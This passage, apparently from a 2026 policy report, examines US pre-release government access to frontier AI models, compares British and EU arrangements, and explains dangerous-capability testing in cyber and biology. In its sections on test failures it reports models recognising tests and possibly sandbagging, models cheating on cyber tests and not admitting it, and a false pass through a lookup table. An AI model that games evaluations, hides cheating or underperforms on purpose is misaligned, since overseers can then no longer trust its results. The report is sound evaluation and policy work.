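Koopman is right about the law, but in practice the NSA can hardly benchmark a model it has never used, so before release it depends on the developer to offer access. The order therefore lets developers ask whether a model they are still building qualifies for the label. The label itself also imposes no legal duties.

The developer of a covered model may next give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The order doesn't specify whether access means an account, a version without safeguards or the weights, so the developer and the government have to negotiate the type of access, which affects what testers can conclude more than anything else does.

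The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. These organisations receive a powerful model early, chiefly so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that might receive covered models, but it gives no criteria for choosing between candidates. According to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, the law firm A&O Shearman urged companies to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances, which suggests that a company's contacts may matter as much as its security.

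The last part of section 3 bars anyone from reading it as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This protects companies less than it appears to, because officials can still use other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves the powers that departments already have. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the administration's conduct a "stark contradiction" of the order. The conduct contradicted the spirit of the clause, but the wording did not prohibit it.

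### When the 30 days end

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. The public gets the model later, if at all, and the order sets no limit on how much later. Several news reports gave the impression that the 30 days run up to the public release, a mistake that Just Security pointed out. Breaking Defense, for example, described access "for 30 days prior to publication".

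An earlier draft of the order may have caused some of the confusion. In May, Axios described a version that asked developers to share models at least 90 days before public release. Trump then called off a planned signing, and the order he signed in June shortened the period to 30 days and changed the event that ends it. David Sacks welcomed the shorter period as a "game changer" that would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

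The two numbers aren't directly comparable, however. If partners have a model for 60 days before the public does, the government's access can start 90 days before public release, as in the draft. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration had approved a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress. If the government had received the model 30 days before the partners did, it would have had access for 42 days by 8 July. That assumes officials kept their access while the partners had theirs, which the order doesn't settle.

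### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials went through it with the leading companies the next day but did not plan to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who has seen it.

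Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them, some of whom may be relying on memory. Companies had sent back edits to a draft, but officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final text, according to Axios.

Sources describe a framework for closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but say it does not clearly define either phrase. One source told Axios that the government's definition amounted to "you know what I mean".

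The framework covers only closed models, but in late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The NSA can download an open-weight model as soon as anyone else can, so the framework's limit only deprives it of early access to those models.

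Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a near-final model gives officials a better idea of what customers will get, but by then the company's staff may have been using the model for some time. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company shared it with selected cyber defenders, so a window starting 30 days before that sharing would have opened 12 days after employees began using the model.

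According to Axios, models under review would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If that is right, a company would lose research time as well as sales during a review, and the review would be the first federal check on internal use. But the wording is unclear about whose employees would be limited, and it is hard to believe that OpenAI or Anthropic would give up its best model for a month. Storing the models may also mean that the government receives copies of the weights, though nobody has confirmed that publicly.

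### Can a company refuse?

At least formally, a developer can refuse to give the government access to a model before release. The order contains no penalty for refusing, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory scheme because no existing statute clearly supports one.

The case that the scheme is voluntary in name only rests mainly on events in June. Two weeks after the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Sam Altman announced this as "bad news". Officials approved the partners one by one, according to Gao. The left-leaning Center for American Progress considers the treatment of Anthropic an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concludes that the order created an involuntary system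 of preapproval. If VandeHei is correct that the administration has since rejected or pulled back several models, these critics have a strong case.

Meta, however, had not signed an agreement by late June, and there is no public sign that the government punished it. Companies also have their own reasons to take part. The government's approval may help them sell to cautious customers, and participants get to shape rules that their smaller rivals will have to follow. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that Chinese developers don't care about that.

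OpenAI and Anthropic no longer seem able to refuse the government access to their models before release, but pressure is a poor substitute for a legal right. A company that fears the White House will hand over its model, but it may share as little else as possible and not disclose what it is training next. Under a statute, officials could request specific documents and earlier versions of the model, and a court could settle disputes over what they were entitled to see.

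Pressure also leaves companies unsure what to prepare for. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. A developer that doesn't know the standard can't test against it months ahead and has to wait to see how officials react. Ropes & Gray expects that if most companies join, taking part could become the accepted standard of care, and companies that stay out could be worse off. That would bring more companies into the scheme without making its requirements clearer.

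### How far models move in 30 days

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, counts a task as within a model's reach if the model succeeds half the time, and uses mostly software tasks. Growth over one month is

2^(1/3.6) ≈ 1.21,

or about 21%. The best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours in November. On this trend, the figure would be about 33 hours by the end of a 30-day review. Over the 90 days in the May draft, growth would be about 78%, and the figure would reach 48 hours.

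The 21% growth is for the field as a whole, so it indicates roughly how far the developer's next model may have advanced by the time officials finish testing the current one. The model under review doesn't improve during testing unless its developer keeps training it. The figure is also an average, and abilities tend to jump when a company finishes a new model, so one month may bring no change and the next a great deal. Skill at hacking may also grow faster or slower than skill at ordinary software work.

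A result that is 21% out of date is still useful. Over a year, the same trend compounds to a factor of about ten, so last year's result is almost useless for judging this year's models, and last year's tests may be too easy for them. A 30-day window is therefore long enough only if the testers have their tests ready on the first day. If they spend three weeks negotiating access and connecting the model to their software, they have nine days left for testing.

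Extending the window to 90 days would give testers more time to find hidden abilities, but it would also lengthen the delay for companies that wait. The main weakness would remain, because the timing would still depend on a planned release. A company could use a much more capable model in-house for months without starting the current 30-day window. If officials could instead test each company's best internal model every month, their latest results would rarely be more than about 21% behind on METR's trend. Companies wouldn't have to delay anything during the tests, and officials could track how quickly each ability was growing.

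### Britain asks and the EU can demand

Britain has obtained deep access to models without forcing developers to provide it. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes the "deep system access" that developers gave to British and American testers in 2025. Granados Hernández of the Center for European Policy Analysis writes that Britain's AI Security Institute is respected in both Washington and Brussels, and that its partnership with the United States builds on Britain's membership of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking countries.

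Developers can also refuse access, as Anthropic reportedly did in September when it withheld its latest model from UK AISI. American policy may make such refusals more common. It is unclear whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner under the August framework, and Britain did not respond when Axios asked about it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). British access to American models may now depend partly on the framework's terms, which the White House won't publish.

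Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the Commission the legal right to evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents don't show whether it is complying, or when the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can require access through the developer's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
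|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Agreements with CAISI and the framework under Executive Order 14409 | Agreements with UK AISI | AI Act |
| Usual timing | Before release, and afterwards under CAISI's agreements | Before and after release | Mainly once a model is on the market |
| Cost of refusing | No stated penalty, but possible retaliation | No legal penalty | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

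The Act exempts much research before a model reaches the market, so the EU's right to demand access is weakest when Britain's agreements are most useful. That right also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Engineers who want a test to succeed will explain how the model works and help fix the software when it breaks, but a company under investigation may answer only what the law requires.

*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* recommends making UK AISI an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers, while keeping its cooperative approach. It also suggests offering free evaluations and safety certificates to open-weight developers, whom the American framework leaves out. Certificates would attract companies that want to reassure customers, but a developer that expected a bad result could decline. A legal right to test any frontier model from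 the day a company's staff start using it would cover that developer too, and UK AISI could use this right only on companies that stop cooperating.

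## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Testers with access to a model still have to find a way to measure the dangers they worry about, such as whether it could help criminals break into hospitals. They mostly use capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do. CAISI's national security evaluations cover cyber, chemical and biological abilities, according to NIST (2026).

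Methods for testing models are still new. NIST concedes that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid. In July 2026, nine countries and the European Union published shared guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Under this guidance, evaluators should decide why they are testing, and exactly which ability they want to measure, before they choose any tasks. CAISI's draft guidance, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also starts with objectives. Without them, it is easy to run a popular test because it is available and work out afterwards what the score meant.

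The fullest public results on American models in 2026 are British, partly because the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June.

### From a threat to a score

UK AISI tested whether Anthropic's Mythos Preview could take over a company's network for an attacker who had already got into part of it. The institute built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where the model must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones so that models earn credit for partial progress. This can show models getting closer to completing the attack before any of them succeeds.

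The institute also sets shorter "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden string of characters. Each task tests one or two skills, while the simulated network tests whether a model can combine many over a long attack, which is closer to what a criminal would need.

Evaluators also need a baseline, such as the performance of experts or older models, to judge whether a score of 10% is impressive. UK AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. To set a human baseline for its shorter tasks, it timed experts on just over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest.

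The next step is elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. The testers gave the models standard hacking tools and let each attempt run to 100 million tokens. A serious attacker would provide at least as much, and a model limited to a short conversation would have looked far weaker.

In April, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated network attack. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. It failed on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site. But it got stuck in the site's ordinary office systems, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial equipment.

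A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate behind each result on The Last Ones.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | 95% interval for The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | Not solved | 7%–65% |
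| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 26%–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not solved | 7%–65% |

The newer version of Mythos finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. This is better evidence of improvement than its success rate on The Last Ones, which seems to have doubled. The doubling is weak evidence on its own because two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. Anthropic had not released a new model between the two tests, so a government that tests only one version may soon have an out-of-date result.

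UK AISI judged in April that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it initial access. The simulated networks had no human defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

### When 30% becomes 97%

A threshold ties a test result to an action, such as delaying a release, and much depends on how officials define it. UK AISI's reports on Mythos do not set one, and the American threshold under Executive Order 14409 is classified.

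Suppose a model succeeds at a simulated attack in 6 of 20 attempts. The observed success rate is 30%, and the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%. If attempts are independent, the chance that an attacker who tries ten times will succeed at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.30)¹⁰ ≈ 0.97,

or 97%. Now suppose the government has set its threshold at 50%.

| Number compared with the threshold | Value | Verdict |
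|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 30% | Below |
| Lower end of the interval | 12% | Below |
| Upper end of the interval | 54% | Above |
| Chance of at least one success in ten attempts | 97% | Above |

All four numbers come from the same 20 attempts, and which one is relevant depends on the threat. A spy who gets only one chance before the defenders notice has roughly a 30% chance of success. For a criminal who can start again after each failure, using more computing time, the chance is closer to 97%. The 97% figure also depends less on the small sample than one might expect. Even if the true success rate were only 12% per attempt, ten attempts would produce at least one success 72% of the time.

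But the attempts may not be independent. If the testers made one attempt at each of 20 tasks, and the model can always solve six of them and never the other 14, the score is still 30%. An attacker with a randomly chosen task would then have only a 30% chance of succeeding in ten attempts, because repetition doesn't help. Testers can tell these cases apart by repeating each task several times.

The choice of tasks adds further uncertainty. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The estimate for the wider population has a wider uncertainty interval because the testers may have happened to pick easy or hard questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark's questions but not on the wider population. A government usually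 cares about the wider population, since no attacker will face the exact tasks in the test.

More attempts would narrow the interval, but getting it to about ten percentage points either side of 30% takes around 80 attempts. At 100 million tokens each, one task and one model would require 8 billion tokens. UK AISI has released a free tool that should reduce the computing needed by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough and using the computing where uncertainty remains.

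Officials should decide which number they will use, and how many tries they assume an attacker gets, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise people who want to approve a model will quote the 30% and people who want to stop it will quote the 97%. It also makes sense to require stronger evidence for decisions with greater consequences. If the upper estimate crosses the threshold for the threat in question, that is enough to justify more testing, but withdrawing a model from customers should require that the lower estimate crosses it too. In this example the lower estimate does, at 72%, assuming the attacker gets ten independent tries.

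### Why safeguards need their own test

Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks with its safeguards removed, but only 2% in the version customers use. Testers with access only to the public version could not tell this model from one that was bad at hacking, even though a jailbreak could raise its score to 60%. Testing only the version without safeguards overstates what a criminal with an ordinary account can do today.

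A capability test measures how often a model succeeds when no safeguards restrict it, while a safeguard test measures how much skill and time someone needs to make the model comply, and whether one method works for many requests. The international guidance treats safeguard testing as separate work and does not cover it. The US government restricted Fable 5 in June because of a finding by Amazon's researchers about its safeguards.

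A finding that a model's safeguards work can become outdated overnight, because anyone may discover a new jailbreak. In February, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces "universal" jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But once testers have shown that a model can do something dangerous, that version will still be able to do it next year.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, May 2026) reports a trial that UK AISI commissioned from RAND, a research institute. The researchers gave 157 people hacking challenges and let half of them use American AI models. Access to the models made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, novices with AI were 18 percentage points more likely to finish than novices without it. The difference was five points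 for people with technical backgrounds.

But half of the people with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial is therefore decent evidence about criminals who use ordinary accounts, but much weaker evidence about how much the models could have helped someone with a jailbreak. Refusals may matter less in other fields. A Scale Labs study of novices doing computer-based biology tasks found that refusals did not meaningfully limit access to most of the relevant information.

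The RAND trial, which ended in January 2026, measured how much AI helped a person carry out an attack. Three months later, Mythos carried out a simulated attack by itself, so studies of how AI helps people carry out attacks now cover only part of the threat.

### Can an AI agent rebuild a biological tool?

Biologists use specialised AI tools to design proteins and other molecules, and some developers keep their code private to prevent misuse. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that general-purpose coding agents could get round such safeguards by modifying harmful tools or building new ones.

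UK AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested part of that threat. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reported in October how well coding agents could rebuild three published tools: ProteinMPNN, which finds a protein sequence to fit a given shape; RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures; and a commercial tool for designing molecules, which the paper does not name. The agents had no internet access. They received training data, 12 hours on one graphics chip, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool.

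The original tool's score is the baseline and counts as 100%. The researchers also ran the original developers' training code, where it was public, under the same time and computing limits. Each agent made three attempts per condition. These are the results for the two American models when they had the whole paper.

| Tool | Claude Opus 5, average (best) | GPT-5.6 Sol, average (best) | Original training code, same limits |
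|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN | 109.5% (112.5%) | 90.5% (94.1%) | 89% |
| Molecular design tool | 100.7% (101.4%) | 99.5% (99.6%) | Not public |
| RFdiffusion3 | 22.8% (60.0%) | 99.6% (105.3%) | 0% |

The table is misleading without its notes because GPT-5.6 Sol's score on RFdiffusion3 is a false pass. The model returned a lookup table of known structures instead of building a tool that generates proteins, and between 86% and 98% of its answers nearly matched existing entries in a public database. The results therefore don't show that American models can rebuild all three tools. The attempts cost between about $13 and $31 on average, depending on the tool, including those by two Chinese models that the researchers also tested.

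Claude Opus 5's best attempts at RFdiffusion3 are doubtful too. Almost none of the proteins contained a kind of folded sheet that appears in nearly all of the original tool's output, and leaving it out may make the test easier to pass. The researchers counted no attempt as a clear success. Scores above 100% on ProteinMPNN don't show that the agents made a better tool, since they knew the measure and worked towards it.

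With RFdiffusion3, the choice between the best and average score matters again. Claude Opus 5 scored 7.4%, 60.0% and 1.1% in three attempts, so its best score would cross a 50% threshold but its average would not. Muthupandiyan and colleagues prioritize the best attempt in their discussion, arguing that someone copying a tool would try several times and keep the version that worked. That is reasonable if the person can tell which version worked. A hacker can tell when the stolen data arrives, but someone designing molecules may need a laboratory to find out whether a design is any good.

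The failures are also hard to interpret, because the original RFdiffusion3 code scored zero under the same limits. Twelve hours on one chip may be too little, and a patient group could use much more computing time. Three tools are too few for general conclusions, as the researchers say, and each score covers only part of what a tool does. The test supports the modest claim that withholding code no longer guarantees control over the simpler tools, at least when suitable training data is available.

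### How a test can miss a danger

Weak elicitation is probably the most common cause of false assurance. UK AISI limits each of its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over the years. GPT-5.5 fully solved five of the six longest tasks within that limit, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed. The usual sign of weak elicitation is a score that is still rising when the token budget runs out. On UK AISI's simulated networks, scores were still rising even at 100 million tokens.

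Poor software can have the same effect. In a side experiment, Muthupandiyan and colleagues changed the software that connected the models to their tools, and one open-weight model's score on ProteinMPNN with the full paper fell from 72% to zero. The model probably could no longer use the tools properly. Testers who had used only the second set-up might have concluded that the model was harmless. When a model scores zero on one test but does well on others, testers have reason to check the software.

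Seeing no successes is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if testers make too few attempts. A model that fails 20 times in a row could still have a 14% success rate, which would give an attacker a 78% chance of at least one success in ten tries.

Models can also recognise tests. In April, UK AISI reported that an AI agent working in one of its closed test environments had identified the organisation by name. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual or deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can read the model's written reasoning and compare its results in obvious tests with those in realistic work, but nobody can make a test environment perfectly realistic. A poor score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the model could not react to the test.

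A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that their scores no longer distinguish them. Mythos solved all six of UK AISI's longest short-format tasks every time, even with the token limit. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, so the results could not show whether the model's limit was 13 hours or several weeks. A saturated test can still show that a model has an ability, but not how fast that ability is growing.

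Governments use trends in AI capabilities to prepare for future models. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could handle was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster trend. The institute could not say whether they marked a new pace or a one-off jump, partly because it had only six tasks at the long end of its scale. It is now building harder test networks with active defences.

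### How a test can exaggerate a danger

False alarms often occur when a model reaches the goal in a way the testers did not intend. In a cyber test, a model that finds the answer online gets the same score as one that hacks the target. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found in July that every model it checked sometimes broke the rules of its cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the testing software. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

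The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked afterwards, and their written reasoning often left it out. The institute therefore has people review the records of its published tests by hand. It believes that no successful cheating has inflated its reported scores, but it can't be certain, because its reviewers may have missed some.

Better elicitation can make this worse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute gives models open internet access to find out what misuse could achieve, but the same access lets a model look up answers. Cutting the connection would prevent that and unauthorised actions like those in July, but the test may then underestimate what an attacker could do, because an attacker would certainly be online.

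A model may also have seen the task, or its solution, in training. Signs of this contamination include producing details that the testers never gave it and doing much worse on new problems of the same kind. Muthupandiyan and colleagues had another AI model read the records of all 72 attempts at rebuilding biological tools, and it flagged 24 for clear or possible signs that the tested model had relied on memory. Seventeen of those involved ProteinMPNN, the oldest and most copied of the tools. CAISI checked DeepSeek V4 by comparing its results on different problems. According to NIST, the model did worse on some benchmarks that its developer had not featured.

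A contaminated result can still indicate a real risk. If a model can build ProteinMPNN because it remembers the code, someone who wants ProteinMPNN can still use the model to build it. But testers can't conclude that the model would do as well with a tool it had never seen, which matters more to a government worried about tools that are still secret.

The largest gap is usually between test conditions and real-world conditions. UK AISI's undefended networks are one example, but the gap has been measured better in biology. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading American models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Those models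 had done better than experts on written biology tests.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The researchers suggest that novices could not recognise wrong answers or did not know what to ask next, whereas experts write the questions in most benchmarks.

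This trial's result is less reassuring than it may appear, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the result is not a reliable estimate for today's models.

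UK AISI has contrasting findings. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports a result from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025: non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. The two results are compatible, because someone who can write a feasible plan may not be able to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, notes that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge.

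Laboratory trials are the best available check on written tests, but the Los Alamos researchers warn that they can take months to plan and run. If a government waited for a trial before every decision, its decisions would lag behind the release of new models. It would do better to use written tests, which are quicker, to decide which models need attention, and laboratory trials to find out how reliable those tests are.

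### Secret benchmarks and public ones

Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified benchmark. Keeping it secret makes sense because a realistic test may contain an unpatched software flaw or a question about weapons design, and publishing it would help the people it is meant to guard against. Public tasks also end up in training data, and a model may then score well only because it has memorized the answers.

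Secrecy also hides mistakes in testing. AISI found that it had set up one of its cyber tests incorrectly, making the task impossible to solve. A model that fails such a task looks weak, and a reader who sees only the final score can't tell that the task was broken. For the biological tools, the published details let any reader see that GPT-5.6 Sol's 105% result was worthless. If the same number had come from a classified test, an official could have quoted it as proof of a dangerous ability, and the developer might not have been able to respond.

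An agency with a classified benchmark has to find faulty questions itself or bring in reviewers with security clearance. NIST used the results of 22 models to estimate how difficult each question in a public benchmark was, which helps identify questions that may be faulty. The question writers' own difficulty ratings were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models. An agency could run the same analysis on secret tasks without revealing them.

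There are options between full secrecy and full publication. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST began a programme in July that tests models on data their developers have not seen. UK AISI publishes results and much of its method, though until December 2025 it shared its findings mainly with government and the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

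The NSA could keep every task secret and still publish the number of tasks, the attempts and computing budget for each, the human baseline and the width of the uncertainty intervals. It could also release old tasks once every new model solves them and any flaws they rely on have been fixed. These disclosures would let outsiders see whether a finding rests on a few attempts or hundreds, without helping a developer train a model to score just below the threshold.

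## How intelligence agencies assess AI at home and abroad

A test shows what one model could do when it was tested. A president will also want to know what foreign developers are building in private, how fast they are catching up, and whether spies are stealing from American companies. Intelligence agencies exist to answer such questions, and abroad they can intercept messages and recruit informants. Their legal powers at home are so limited that they depend on the companies' goodwill almost as much as CAISI does.

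### Four different jobs

Intelligence agencies have at least four different tasks involving AI, and an agency can be good at one and poor at another.

| Job | Typical question | Main US bodies | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models on classified systems and threats | Could this model break into a military network? | NSA, Energy Department | Developers decide what access to give |
| Collecting information on foreign developers | What is DeepSeek training now? | CIA, NSA | Foreign companies hide their best work |
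| Writing estimates for leaders | How far behind is China? | National Intelligence Council, which works for the DNI | Evidence is thin and soon out of date |
| Protecting companies from espionage | Is an employee passing secrets to a foreign state? | FBI, NSA | Companies have to let the agencies in |

Assessments of AI at home and abroad depend on one another. To estimate when a Chinese developer will match Mythos, an analyst needs test results for Mythos, some idea of whether anyone has stolen its weights, and reports from inside the Chinese company. This information may be in separate classified files, and few people may have access to all of them.

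Collecting information abroad is the most traditional of the four. In its *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community*, the Washington think tank SCSP urged the incoming administration to make foreign technology a top priority, which implies that it wasn't one already. Trump did something close to this on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the DNI to prioritise foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness, from chips and data centres to models and government policy. Most tasks in the memorandum have a deadline of 90 or 120 days, but this one has none. The agencies' budgets for it are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much changed.

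### What agencies may not do at home

American law treats OpenAI and DeepSeek differently. The NSA can try to intercept messages between DeepSeek's engineers in China without asking a judge. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, still governs most American intelligence work and protects "US persons". These include companies incorporated in the United States, such as OpenAI, unless a foreign government directs and controls them. The FBI leads intelligence work inside the country. Other agencies may not collect foreign intelligence there to learn about the domestic activities of US persons, such as training a model in Texas.

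The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires the government to show a court probable cause to believe that a target is a foreign power or works for one before wiretapping them in the United States for intelligence purposes. An engineer whom the FBI suspects of spying for China might meet that test. The NSA can't tap a company's servers to find out what its next model can do only because the company is building something dangerous. The CIA has even less authority to investigate at home, because the National Security Act of 1947 denies it police powers, subpoena powers and any internal security role.

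Many of these limits followed Senate investigations in the 1970s, which found that the NSA had spent three decades reading Americans' international telegrams. The telegraph companies had voluntarily handed over the messages, so a company's consent may do little to protect its customers.

The agencies nevertheless now rely on consent. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, lets them use public information and anything a company agrees to share, which covers CAISI-style access agreements and the voluntary framework in which the NSA decides which models count as covered. The June memorandum likewise refers to partnerships with "willing" companies. The NSA can't avoid the need for consent by asking a foreign ally to spy on OpenAI, because the order also forbids agencies to ask others to do anything it prohibits the agencies from doing themselves.

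The limits apply to secret surveillance, so Congress could still require companies to report openly. A law like Biden's 2023 reporting rule would give analysts more useful information than most wiretaps. Without one, American agencies could know more about an unreleased Chinese model than about an unreleased American one, and their estimates of the gap between the two countries would be less reliable about the American side.

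Agencies also learn about models by using them, and the memorandum directs them to buy the most advanced ones quickly from several suppliers. Political disputes can interrupt this access. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of White House limits on Anthropic's newest models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Further interruptions are possible because the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year for purposes such as testing and sharing intelligence on threats. They would be wise to use these waivers, because a company in dispute with the government may still have the most dangerous model.

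### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that in a classified test, Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Warner said he heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

Nobody at the hearing could confirm Senator Warner's remark. The official notice, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, none from the NSA or Anthropic: one from an industry association, two from think tanks and one from the research institute AI Now. David Feith (2026), the witness with the most national security experience, devoted his written testimony to competition with China and export controls. At a hearing on another subject, Warner was summarizing what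 a general had told him. The blog Virtual Uncle traces how a screenshot then spread online with the caption "NSA confirms", although no agency had confirmed anything. In the longer quotation on the blog, Warner is relieved that it was Anthropic that built the model.

An unnamed American official gave a milder version twelve days later. According to *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for using the model to secure important software. Mythos identified weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems within hours, but the official said this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

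The two accounts differ on the most important point. Attackers can't use many software flaws, because other defences block the way to them or nobody can turn them into a working attack. Warner could also have meant either the NSA's own systems or the whole government's by "our classified systems", and "almost all" might refer only to the systems in the test.

Neither man described the conditions, and these could change the meaning of the result completely:

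- Mythos may have worked on live networks or on copies of them.
- The agencies may have given it passwords, network maps or source code.
- Human experts may have guided it and picked out the useful findings.
- Defenders may have been trying to stop it, or may have been under orders to leave it alone.

Governments normally keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so the testers presumably started Mythos inside them, whereas a foreign hacker would first have to get in. UK AISI's simulated company network also started Mythos inside and had no active defenders. A model that can take over such a network could very plausibly find serious flaws in real government systems within hours, but the UK AISI test is not evidence that it could take over nearly all of those systems while skilled staff fought back.

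The unnamed official's version is more credible, though the official may have wanted to calm people down. It fits the British evidence, and "found ways in" could easily have turned into "broke in" as the story passed from the testers to a general and then to a senator.

More than 100 security experts, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the administration to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's models. They called Mythos "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). UK AISI's tests partly support them. Mythos was clearly ahead in April, but by May GPT-5.5 had matched its April score on the main simulated network. The experts wanted the restrictions lifted and had no particular knowledge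 of the classified test. If they are right, the test is more worrying, because several other models might have found the same flaws.

The NSA could clear up much of this without revealing any weaknesses by publishing what access the model had at the start, whether anyone was defending, and how many of the flaws led to a working attack. The flaws matter only until someone repairs them. According to SOFX, a security news site, Executive Order 14409 created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check reported flaws in civilian systems and decide which to patch first.

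### How analysts write an estimate

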